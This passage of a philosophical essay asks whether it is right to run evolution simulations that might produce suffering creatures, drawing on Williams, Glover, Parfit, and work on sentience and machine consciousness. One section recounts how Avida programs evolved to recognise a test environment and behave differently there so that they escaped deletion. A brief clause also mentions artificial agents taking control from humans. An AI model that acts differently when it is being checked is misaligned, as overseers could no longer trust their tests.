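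Julie's question about how one project would stop another concerns d. A creator who runs a simulation doesn't use up anything the rival needs. Software is easy to copy, and a published success shows others that the method works. So d may be close to zero, in which case the creator's run only adds to the suffering. The value of d could even be negative. If the creator's success raised the probability of the rival's run from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected total suffering would be 60 + 90 = 150.

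In some circumstances, one creator's run could realistically prevent a rival's. There might be only one suitable computer, or one funder willing to pay for one run. A rival who only wanted the answer to a scientific question might also be satisfied with the creator's published results. But the worst rivals are the hardest to stop by publishing, because someone who wants creatures to rule over or torment will still want their own.

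### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, describes a case where someone else is certain to do the work if the person asked refuses. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of supporting the family falls on his wife. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without George, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. He is making the offer partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

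Williams thinks a utilitarian will find it obvious that George should accept. But the laboratory in George's case has a single vacancy, so if he takes it, the zealous chemist doesn't get it. Most evolution simulations lack this feature, because someone who starts a new simulation fills no vacancy. The replacement argument therefore works better for an engineer invited to join a simulation that is going ahead regardless. If the engineer would add painkillers and a sanctuary, and the next candidate wouldn't, taking the job could spare many creatures a great deal of suffering.

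Williams doubts that the utilitarian answer is obvious, and perhaps that it is right. He thinks utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and he connects this idea with integrity. On the utilitarian view, you are as responsible for an outcome you knowingly fail to prevent as for one you bring about. George's opposition to chemical weapons is then one consideration among many, and he may have to act against it because of what other people plan to do. Likewise, utilitarianism could require almost anyone to run a cruel simulation if it would replace a rival's slightly crueler one.

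Williams's second example shows why it is odd to blame the person who refuses. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams says that Jim's refusal does not make Pedro shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative". Similarly, if someone declines to start a milder simulation and a rival then starts a cruel one, the rival is carrying out the rival's own plan.

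This doesn't settle what Jim should do, and Williams allows that shooting one captive may be the right answer. He also remarks that George's wife has some reason to care about her husband's integrity, whereas the captives quite properly have no interest in Jim's. The creatures in a rival's simulation would have no interest in the creator's integrity either. If running a gentler simulation were the only way to prevent a far worse one, it would be hard to explain to the victims of the worse one why the creator's principles mattered more than their suffering.

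Running the simulation oneself is rarely the only way to reduce the suffering a rival would cause. Williams admits that his examples arbitrarily rule out other courses of action. A creator who knows about a cruel project could report it, press for a law against it, or offer the rival the means to make it less cruel.

### Glover's defence of looking at consequences

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the same excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He points out that it would also cover a hired killer or someone supervising a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, since someone else would always be willing to do the job. Few people take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences, as he does. He responds by looking for consequences that people have missed.

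Some people overlook the effect of their actions because the problem is so large. A gift that saves one person from famine barely reduces the famine, but it matters a great deal to that person. Similarly, one more simulation would matter to the creatures in it as much as if it were the only one, even though its creator might say it hardly matters in a world that already has thousands.

Others overlook a harm because many people share in causing it. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers still go hungry, although no bandit takes enough from any villager for the loss to be noticed. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to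 one lunch. Likewise, an engineer who writes a tiny part of a large simulation can't treat their share of the harm as zero.

Glover thinks the most promising reply to the weapons scientist is to count the side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, whereas the rival, if turned away, may not care whether the next job is useful. Refusing on principle may also make such research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible will have to pretend for years, and the habit of deceiving people may spread to the rest of their life.

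All of this could apply to a creator, but Glover doesn't think side effects always favour refusing. If the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospects, taking the job may have better consequences. Glover is prepared to accept the argument that someone else would do it anyway when it still holds after all the consequences are considered.

Glover is less patient with people who refuse to take part however much others suffer as a result. In his Nobel lecture, Alexander Solzhenitsyn gave the principle that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not with my help. Glover objects that keeping one's hands clean in this way usually harms others. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who once gave a beggar an onion. Her guardian angel uses it to pull her out of a burning lake, but when other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away because it is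 her onion, and it breaks. Glover says we can admire people who can't bring themselves to kill without agreeing that they always choose rightly.

### Parfit's moral mathematics

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, also accepts part of the replacement argument. He holds that an act harms people, in the morally relevant sense, only if they would have suffered less harm had the agent acted differently. A similar rule applies to benefits. Suppose you can save either J's life or K's arm, and you know that someone else will save J if you don't. You should save K's arm, because J will live either way. What other people would do therefore matters a great deal, and someone who takes a job to keep out a crueller candidate reasons the same way.

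But Parfit thinks it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet both have acted wrongly, because together they killed him. The same reasoning applies to two engineers who each send the command to start a simulation in the same second, when one command would be enough. Neither engineer makes a difference alone, but under Parfit's principle both act wrongly, because together they cause the creatures' suffering.

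The principle's implications are less clear if the second engineer only stands ready to send the command should the first refuse. The second has not yet contributed to the harm, so it is doubtful that the two have acted together. Parfit also describes a case where someone else's wrongdoing does change what you may do. X has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life, but only in a way that immediately and painlessly kills the poisoned man. Parfit says that Y should save the other person, and that X is the real murderer.

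The creator's case differs from Y's, though a defender of displacement might compare the creator to Y and the cruel rival to X. The poisoned man loses almost nothing, since he was about to die anyway, and the same is true of the captive Jim would shoot. The creator's creatures, however, would never have existed in the rival's simulation. The creator makes them suffer to prevent other creatures from existing and suffering more. A consequentialist won't mind this, but someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice one being for another could accept what Y does and still object to what the creator does.

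Parfit's warning about small chances helps the creator more. He argues that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, particularly when many components each carry that risk every day. A small chance of preventing a disaster deserves the same attention. If the rival's simulation would cause a million units of suffering, then even at d = 0.001 the creator's run would prevent an expected 800 units while causing 60.

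The creator must then also count the small chances that running the simulation will inspire someone else to run an equally cruel one, and that publicly refusing will discourage someone from doing so. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, and someone who already wants to run the simulation will be tempted to pay most attention to whatever favors running it.

### When everyone expects someone else to do it

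Suppose a foundation will pay for one evolution simulation and invites two laboratories to apply. Both would prefer that nobody ran it, but each expects the other to apply and thinks itself kinder, so each applies to keep the other out. Each is right that the other will apply and that winning the funding would stop the other from running the simulation, but at most one can be right about being kinder. The simulation goes ahead, although it would not have if both had declined.

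Parfit describes a similar problem, in which two people each make the best choice given what the other does, but together could have reached a better outcome. He concludes that doing the best thing in the circumstances isn't enough, and that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and whether they could persuade the others. The two laboratories might be able to agree not to run the simulation just by talking to each other.

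When many people could run the simulation, the expectation that someone will can reinforce itself. Each laboratory that starts one because it expects others to makes it more reasonable for the next to expect the same. Glover compares such spirals to a run on a currency, where falling confidence leads people to stop buying it, which lowers confidence further. A refusal can have the opposite effect, because acts of moral independence, Glover writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He admits that it is very hard to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so a creator can't count on one refusal to start one.

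Glover finds little use in the common reply to the replacement argument, "What if everyone did that?" If you describe the act in full, as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, asking what would happen if everyone did it tends to give the same answer as asking what would happen if only you did. If you leave out what others will do, following the answer can be dangerous. For example, a country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed when no others did.

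A creator who refuses alone runs no comparable risk. When d is zero, refusing prevents 60 units of suffering whether or not the rival goes ahead. A creator who only wants less suffering therefore does not need to wait for anyone else's promise.

Even where running the simulation would stop someone else from running it, accepting the argument raises another worry. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes on Glover's essay, describes the danger that people would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour by claiming that it made no difference. Glover replies partly that most people can understand the subtleties, and partly that a consequentialist can consistently hold a morality that sometimes has to be practised in secret. But secrecy would remove outside checks on a creator, and a rival who would give up on learning that someone else had got there first would never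 find out.

### Would winning let the creator set the rules?

Parfit discusses the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which people often present as a trap for both sides. On this view, each side has a reason to develop new weapons whatever the other secretly does, either to avoid falling behind or to gain an advantage, although both would be better off if neither developed them. Parfit doubts that the two sides are so trapped in practice, because each can see at least what the other deploys and knows that its choices now will affect what the other does later.

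A creator who appeals to a race also has to explain what the winner gains. New weapons might let one country dictate to another, but having the first population of sentient creatures gives nobody power over other people's computers. Daniel hoped the Phites would give him such power, but they escaped. Racing also makes it harder to keep the promises that were supposed to make the winner better than the rivals, because impatience can lead a creator to use harsher methods, as it led Daniel to use famine.

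A more modest version of the claim is plausible. The first laboratory to run such a simulation openly might establish habits that later ones copy, such as monitoring for distress or letting an outsider stop the run, since researchers do copy one another's methods. But a laboratory could publish most of the rules and tools for this without creating anything that suffers, and could test many of them on simulations that stop before sentience emerges. It might need sentient creatures to find out whether a painkiller worked, but that would justify a small experiment much more easily than simulating a whole history of life.

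### Agreements and bans

Creators who would hold back if others did too can make a conditional agreement, in which each promises to refrain if everyone else makes the same promise. Parfit thinks this can work among people who can communicate and trust one another. Getting everyone to agree is difficult in a large group, though, and he notes that without a world government it may be hard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Laws can partly make up for a lack of trust. Metzinger's moratorium, for example, would bind a creator's rivals as well as the creator.

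In his 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation, Bostrom considered that advanced civilisations might ban ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of people like their forebears, because of the suffering inside them. He added that a civilisation would need the means to enforce the ban as well as agreement on the ethics. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, doubts that every civilisation would choose to ban simulations, given how useful they are for medicine, planning and entertainment. Even if all of them did, Facal says, nothing guarantees that they could stop individuals from running simulations.

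These doubts matter more for Bostrom's question than for a creator's. If you want to know whether simulated people exist anywhere, a few illegal simulations could change the answer. But a ban that cut the number of cruel simulations from 100 to 5 would still prevent 95 of them. It also wouldn't have to cover weather models or anything else that can't feel.

Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, gives rough personal estimates for large simulations of interacting minds, evolved or not. If nothing halts technological progress over the next century, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that such simulations with conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he gives about a 5 percent chance that a universally enforced ban will keep people from running them on a large scale, and about a 25 percent chance that they won't be run on that scale, whether because of a ban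 or for another reason, such as humans losing control to artificial agents who choose not to run them.

On these figures, the chance that people or machines run conscious simulations on a large scale is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. Although a creator could cite this as evidence that someone else will do it, displacing one rival would leave nearly all the suffering in place, because by a large scale Saad means at least thousands of simulations. He also gives a 40 percent chance, if the technology becomes feasible, that people will run such simulations on a large scale without believing anything in them is conscious. Those people wouldn't think a ban on conscious simulations applied to them, so an effective law would need to set limits that a creator can check in advance, such as a cap on the size or complexity of what can evolve.

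George's own field shows that an imperfect ban can still have an effect. Soon after the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* called the legal prohibitions on biological warfare flawed and incomplete. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of such weapons in war but let countries keep them. A 1972 convention banned developing and stockpiling them, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and still ran a huge secret programme. Even so, no government now openly claims to have biological weapons. An older chemist recruiting George for such work today would have to ask him to join a secret programme, and could no longer assure him that the laboratory would remain.

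Inspectors would find some simulations more easily than others. A run on the scale of Earth's history would presumably need an enormous computer, which is expensive and hard to hide. Small programs like Tierra are easy to hide, but they probably contain nothing that a ban needs to protect. The difficult case is a powerful machine that is also easy to hide, like Daniel's crystal. It is five centimetres square and plugs into the underside of a keyboard, but it is so fast that Julie, when she first tests it, wonders whether the whole building is full of processors.

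A common objection to bans is that only scrupulous people obey them, so cruel people would still run the simulations. In the example, such a ban would not prevent the 80 units of suffering expected from the rival. But when d is zero, the scrupulous creator's run would have raised the total to 140, so the ban still prevents 60 units.

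## Which simulated creatures could suffer, and from what stage

Any legal or self-imposed limit on evolution simulations has to take effect before the first creature that can suffer appears. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in a computer could ever suffer, and biologists disagree about when life on Earth first could. Estimates range from the first cells, more than three billion years ago, to animals that lived a little over 500 million years ago.

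### Could anything in a computer feel?

In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same kind of consciousness as the original. His best-known argument for this comes from an earlier paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves normally and keeps saying that the coffee smells good. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, the person's experience must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while they insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible. He concludes that experience depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

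The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), gives two objections to this argument. The first, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that it assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, it would change as chips replaced the neurons, and the person might not notice, because experience can change without seeming to. The second is that no chip could do everything a neuron does. Neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses freely through cell membranes, and some of their electrical spikes seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A chip that copied all of this would need something like a metabolism. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this is compatible with Chalmers's principle. The same organisation could always bring the same experience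 even if only neurons and similar cells can be organised in that way.

Seth holds a form of biological naturalism, a term he takes from the philosopher John Searle. He thinks only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and Seth argues similarly that we shouldn't expect a simulated brain to be conscious. In a LessWrong exchange, *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, someone replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth would agree, since he accepts that simulating a computation can be the same as carrying it out. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like adding or more like rain, and neither example can settle that.

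Seth appeals to what living things do to argue that consciousness is like rain, which a computer can simulate but not produce. A cell constantly rebuilds itself, whereas a computer only makes other things. He also holds that the brain makes predictions mainly to keep the body alive, and that emotions feel good or bad because they help regulate the body. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, points to the unexpected abilities of very simple systems and doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

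Part of Seth's case doesn't apply to creatures that evolved inside a computer. He argues that evolution makes it hard to separate what a brain does from what it is made of. His example is Adrian Thompson's use of a genetic algorithm to evolve circuits on real chips. Some of the circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Because physical evolution exploits physical quirks like these, a brain may be impossible to copy. But a creature in an evolution simulation isn't a copy, and it could only ever exploit simulated quirks, so the computer leaves out nothing it relied on.

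The remaining claim is that consciousness requires life. On that view, the Phites, who eat and heal inside a crystal, aren't conscious, because simulating life doesn't make something alive. Seth doesn't insist that consciousness requires carbon, and he says he isn't trying to show that a conscious artefact is impossible. The Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Mogensen's paper, *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, includes the opposing argument that a simulated brain would believe everything about its own experience that the original believes. If only the original were conscious, it would be a strange coincidence that its beliefs were the true ones. This seems a fair point about people, but it doesn't help with a hatchling, which has no beliefs about its experience.

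A creator who was certain of biological naturalism could run any simulation without worrying that its creatures would suffer, but few people can justify that certainty. A creator who is 80 percent sure of it still takes a one-in-five chance of causing real suffering, possibly on the scale of all the suffering in Earth's history.

### Consciousness without pleasure or pain

Singer holds that moral status requires the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Chalmers offered a counterexample, a conscious being that never feels pleasure or pain, which he calls a philosophical Vulcan. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he adds an argument about people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling should make them stop mattering. If they matter less, then so do real people with a narrow emotional range, a conclusion he calls monstrous.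 Some philosophers object that a Vulcan couldn't want anything, and so would have no interests to protect. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and find that each can occur without the other.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, sides with Singer. He warns that people who picture a Vulcan tend to leave some pleasure in. An injured motorcyclist whose senses are completely numb can still be pleased to have survived, but a true Vulcan could not feel even that pleasure. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel. Smithies replies that this may be so, but it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for that reason, and a rainforest has no welfare. He also borrows an example of a creature whose only experience is pain. It would be better for this creature never to have been conscious, so consciousness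 isn't automatically good for whoever has it, though it may be wonderful that consciousness arose.

The rainforest example shows that our horror at killing Vulcans doesn't prove much. But Chalmers also judges that killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human, and hardly anyone thinks killing a tree is that bad. Roelofs (2022), in *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans*, takes the middle position that consciousness that motivates is what matters.

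This is why Chalmers's view may require the creator to stop earlier. If evolution produces creatures that see and smell before anything feels good or bad to them, nothing suffers during that stage. On Singer's view the creator can still erase everything then without wronging anyone, but on Chalmers's view the simulation already contains beings with some moral status, though he suggests that very simple ones may have little.

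There may never be a stage when the creatures have experiences but none are good or bad. If emotions began as a way of regulating the body, as Seth thinks, some of the first experiences may have been good or bad. If so, both views imply the same stopping point.

### When animals on Earth began to feel

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as a single sign that an animal has become conscious. They start with features that most researchers associate with consciousness, such as combining the senses into one scene, paying attention, holding events together over time, and telling oneself apart from the world. They then look for something an animal could do only if it had all of these features, and they conclude that unlimited associative learning meets that test.

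A sea slug has a limited kind of learning, which lets it learn that a touch predicts a shock. An animal with the unlimited kind can learn that a blue disc with a particular scent means food, even though neither the disc nor the scent means food alone. It can learn this even when the food comes after a delay, build further learning on it, and reverse it if the disc starts to mean danger. Ginsburg and Jablonka find this ability in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees) and some molluscs, such as octopuses. They think it first appeared in the Cambrian, which began about 540 million years ago. They offer it as a sign that consciousness is present, so an animal that lacks it might still be conscious.

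In *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016), Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt use mainly anatomy to reach a similar date for the origin of consciousness, between 560 and 520 million years ago. They look for brains that contain maps of the outside world, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in space. For feelings, they look for behaviour such as weighing a reward against a drawback or seeking out painkillers.

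If either pair is right, stopping at single-celled life leaves a large margin of safety, because Earth had cells for about three billion years before it had any animal that meets these criteria. A creator could then even allow sponges and seaweed. But both pairs started from what accompanies consciousness in humans and worked outwards, so they could easily miss a kind of feeling that has little in common with ours.

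### Are single cells already sentient?

In *The First Minds* (2019), the psychologist Arthur Reber argues that sentience began with life itself and that even bacteria have a primitive form. If feeling started later, there must be an explanation of how matter that felt nothing came to feel something, and Reber thinks every such explanation has failed.

He can also cite the surprisingly flexible behaviour of *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism that lives in ponds. When a stream of particles irritates it, it may bend away, reverse the beating of its tiny hairs to push the particles off, or contract into a ball. If these fail, it detaches itself and swims away. Herbert Spencer Jennings described this early in the twentieth century, and researchers at Harvard found similar behaviour in 2019.

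In *Cell consciousness: a dissenting opinion* (2024), David Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues reply that the theory lacks evidence. Biologists can explain much of what bacteria do. A gut bacterium finds food by using a handful of proteins to compare the concentration of a chemical now with its concentration a few seconds ago. It changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. Nothing in this explanation requires the bacterium to feel hungry, although a sceptic could say the same about explanations of a mouse's behaviour. Placing sentience at the origin of life also leaves Reber's puzzle unsolved, because he still has to explain why the first cell felt something when the chemicals around it did not.

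If Reber is right that cells are sentient, and the same is true of simulated cells, then the creator would have to stop at something simpler than a cell, like Tierra's programs. But Reber rejects the idea that minds are computational, so his theory gives little reason to worry about simulated cells. Neither does the work of the biochemist Nick Lane, which Seth describes. Lane suggests that feeling may have its physical basis in the voltage across a bacterium's membrane, and a simulated membrane has no voltage. To think that a simulated microbe might suffer, someone has to believe both that cells are sentient and that computation is enough for sentience, and most people who hold one of these views reject the other.

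The case for caution about microbes relies on their numbers. Earth has about 10³⁰ of them at any moment. If the chance that they can suffer is one in a billion, and a microbe's suffering would matter a billionth as much as a mouse's, their expected suffering would still equal that of 10¹² mice. This could be a reason to study microbes or a reason to distrust multiplying by tiny, made-up numbers. The creator of a simulation doesn't have to decide which, because they can choose how many microbes it contains. On the same figures, the expected suffering of a trillion simulated cells would equal about a millionth of one mouse's.

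### Why digital organisms may take another route

Nervous systems let the distant parts of a many-celled body act together. A program can usually read any part of its own memory in one step, so it may never evolve anything like a nerve. If it doesn't, its creator couldn't use Feinberg and Mallatt's brain maps to judge whether it can suffer.

The abilities may also evolve in a different order than they did on Earth. In a 2003 experiment with Avida, Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for performing logical operations. In 23 of 50 populations, programs evolved that could perform the hardest operation, comparing two numbers bit by bit and reporting where they matched. These programs had no bodies and almost nothing to perceive. On Earth, animals had eyes for hundreds of millions of years before any could work through a logic problem.

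To save time, a creator might also give the first organisms a ready-made learning routine, and they could then pass Ginsburg and Jablonka's test from the start. That might mean that the simulation began with conscious creatures, or that the test doesn't work on software. In animals, the ability to learn this way comes with everything else a brain does, but a programmer can write it separately.

So a creator can't use dates from Earth's history to decide when to stop the simulation. They would do better to watch for particular abilities, such as learning from harm within a lifetime, and to stop well before those abilities become sophisticated.

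### Flies, worms and small programs

The closest thing to a complete simulated animal in 2026 is probably a fruit fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned an electron-microscope map of one adult female's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons. They connected the untrained network to a simulated body, and the fly found its way around obstacles to 95 percent of the 32 sources of odour. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached only 18 percent. They also made the fly learn to turn away from an odour it had previously approached, by having dopamine neurons control the weakening of certain synapses while it foraged.

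If a living animal learned to avoid a smell, that would be modest evidence that something had felt bad to it, but the same learning is weaker evidence in the model. The researchers call the balance between the neurons that drive approach and those that drive avoidance "the valence". Philosophers use that word for how good or bad an experience feels, but in the model it refers only to a comparison of firing rates.

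The model also differs from a fly in important ways, because a wiring map leaves out how individual neurons behave and how chemicals adjust them. In the unadjusted model, an odour activates 68 percent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, and the cells keep firing after the odour has gone. Minnick and colleagues had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent to get realistic activity. The neuron that triggers an escape couldn't activate the take-off muscle until they added a missing electrical connection by hand. Sandberg's standard is that a copy's activity should look like the animal's, which the model meets well in some places and poorly in others.

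Earlier fly models, from 2019 and 2022, included only about 14 to 15 percent of the fly's neurons, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Fly models also need less hardware than they used to. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a fly's wiring, with about 166,700 neurons, on a single chip. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades. But Minnick and colleagues note that signals in the living worm don't travel as its anatomy predicts, and an open project to simulate the whole animal is still under way. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) mentions models of the worm that include its body and surroundings, as well as a virtual zebrafish.

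None of these simulated animals evolves. The systems that do evolve, such as Tierra and its recent successors, mostly contain small programs. Tierra's entire memory holds 300,000 bits, while the fly model has 11.75 million connections. Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger built in the 1990s, comes somewhat closer to the hypothetical case. Its creatures see, eat, mate, fight and learn, using small neural networks whose structure evolves. But they learn through simple adjustments to the connections, which is well short of the learning Ginsburg and Jablonka look for.

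There is no accepted test for whether any of these creatures feels anything. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories, such as the theory that consciousness consists in making information available across the whole brain. They returned to the approach in 2025. Seth points out that the 2023 list includes only theories on which computation could be enough for consciousness, so it can't help anyone who doubts that. The theories are also unsettled. In 2025, a large collaboration published a test of two leading ones on human volunteers, and the results went against important predictions of both. The indicators are also easy to satisfy by accident. Several theories require signals that loop back, and the unadjusted fly model would meet that requirement because of what seems to be a fault, a loop that keeps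 two thirds of its smell cells firing when there is nothing to smell.

In 2014, Victor Argonov proposed counting a machine as conscious if it raises philosophical puzzles about experience without having learned about them. This test would suit evolved creatures better than chatbots, because creatures in a sealed world haven't read human writing. But passing requires language, so the Phites who starved while making tools would all have failed, and failing doesn't show that a creature feels nothing.

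For now, we can estimate the chance that a simulated creature feels anything only by multiplying guesses. Someone might think there is a 40 percent chance that flies feel anything, a 50 percent chance that computation is enough for feeling, and a 5 percent chance that the fly model captures what matters. Multiplied together, these give the fly model a 1 percent chance of feeling anything. Other people's guesses will differ, but it is hard to get a large number for the fly model, and harder for Tierra's programs. Nothing here suggests that it is wrong to run today's digital evolution simulations.

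### Acting without knowing

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a way to make such decisions without settling what consciousness is. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls something a sentience candidate if it could realistically be sentient, ignoring that possibility would be irresponsible, and we know enough about it to design precautions. He argues that anyone whose actions might make a candidate suffer has to consider which precautions would be proportionate, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens to help decide that. A 2021 review he led for the British government used a related approach. It covered about 300 studies and recommended treating crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient, and British animal welfare law now does so.

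Under this framework, an emulated crab might be a candidate because a real one is. Microbes would have difficulty meeting the second condition, since nobody knows what would make a microbe's life better. An evolved creature could have the same problem if it behaved in ways that suggest suffering but its insides were so unfamiliar that nobody could say what would help. It seems wrong to give it less protection for that reason. Birch also says that rules for artificial sentience should be made with future technology in mind. This matters more for evolution simulations than for most research, because future creatures may be very different from current ones.

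In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take a stricter view and advise against creating anything whose moral status is unclear. With such a being, we risk either sacrificing real people's interests for something that doesn't matter morally or doing something terrible by treating something that does matter as a tool. An engineer could follow this policy by building only simple tools or, one day, only minds that obviously matter. But evolution changes creatures gradually, so a simulation that ended with happy and unmistakably conscious people would first have produced an enormous number of generations of creatures whose moral status was unclear. The policy therefore rules out creating such people by evolution, even if the result would be fine.

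In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, worried that a very powerful AI might predict people by modelling them in such detail that the models were themselves people, whom it would then delete. He proposed a test that may wrongly reject any number of harmless computations but clears one only if it is definitely not a person. Building such a test is easier than explaining consciousness, since you can be sure a pocket calculator isn't a person without knowing what makes someone a person. The creator of an evolution simulation needs a similar test for sentience, which is harder to build because it has to reject far simpler creatures. Rejecting everything would be safe but would rule out any simulation, so a useful test has to clear something as complex as Tierra and reject anything that might be like a fish.

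### A billion years a day

A creator who plans to watch the simulation and stop it in time may not be able to. At a billion simulated years a day, the whole period in which Feinberg and Mallatt place the origin of consciousness, from 560 to 520 million years ago, would pass in less than an hour. If the creator slept for eight hours after the first animals with brains appeared, more than 300 million years would pass. Even if the creator were watching, taking ten minutes to decide whether to stop would let nearly seven million years pass, about as long as humans and chimpanzees have been separate lineages.

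So the simulation has to stop automatically or at a point the creator sets far in advance. It could pause every million years until someone has examined it. If each examination takes an hour, a billion simulated years take about 43 days instead of one, which is slow but bearable. Pauses alone don't solve the problem, because sentience could appear just after one and last almost a million years before the next. The simulation would have to halt at some sign that comes before sentience, such as the first creature that learns anything during its life.

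The creator also has to be careful about what happens when a creature fails the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) describes how this went wrong in Avida. Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he had the system measure each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and delete it if it was faster than its parent. The programs eventually sped up anyway, because they had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves there, which kept them from being deleted. When Ofria made the inputs random, programs evolved that used their speed-boosting tricks only some of the time, so some still passed the test and went on to copy themselves faster.

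If a creator deleted each creature that seemed able to suffer, selection would favour creatures that could suffer without showing the signs. Halting the whole simulation avoids this, but only if the creator does not keep restarting from a saved copy, with different random events, until a run shows no signs. Repeated restarts would also favour runs in which creatures could suffer undetected.

A fixed cap on memory, like the one in Tierra, avoids this problem. It should apply to the whole world and not just to each creature, because programs can use each other's code, as Tierra's parasites did. Nobody knows how much memory a feeling needs, so the creator would have to set the cap far below what the fly model uses and accept that many interesting and harmless creatures would never evolve.

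## Does natural selection produce more suffering than happiness?

If the creator sets the cap too high and creatures that can feel evolve, their lives could contain more suffering than happiness overall, or the reverse. A total utilitarian needs to know which, because it determines how much suffering later happiness has to outweigh. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if the animal stage was worth −1,000, the civilisation had to have at least a one-in-three chance of arising. At −3,000, it would have to be certain to arise. If the animal stage was worth more than zero, there would be no deficit like the one Kahane describes, and the simulation would do more good than harm even if no civilisation arose.

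People who argue for stopping the simulation don't need to know whether natural selection produces more suffering than happiness if they object to imposing suffering on creatures that gain nothing from it, but they do if they rely on a weak procreation asymmetry.

### The argument from surplus offspring

The economist Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, proposed a science that would study whether animals' lives go well for them. He defines an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering. If f(t) is how good or bad the animal feels at time t, with zero for neutral, its welfare over a lifetime is

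∫ f(t) dt

A mild pleasure that lasts all day can therefore outweigh a sharp pain that lasts a minute.

Ng thinks most sentient animals have negative welfare, mainly because they have so many offspring. In a stable population, an average pair leaves two offspring that live to breed, however many it produces. A starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, and an American lobster lays about 8,500 at a time. Selection favours whatever brood size leaves the most survivors, regardless of what happens to the rest. Nearly all the surplus young starve or get eaten before they can mate, and Ng finds it hard to imagine that such lives contain more enjoyment than suffering. Reaching adulthood doesn't guarantee a good life either, because in many species a few strong males do most of the mating and the others compete without success.

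The philosopher Oscar Horta uses the same argument against what he calls the idyllic view of nature. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik adds that small animals such as minnows and insects account for almost all the expected happiness and suffering in nature. Most of their young die within days or weeks. Even the adults live a few years at most, which leaves little time for happiness to make up for a painful death.

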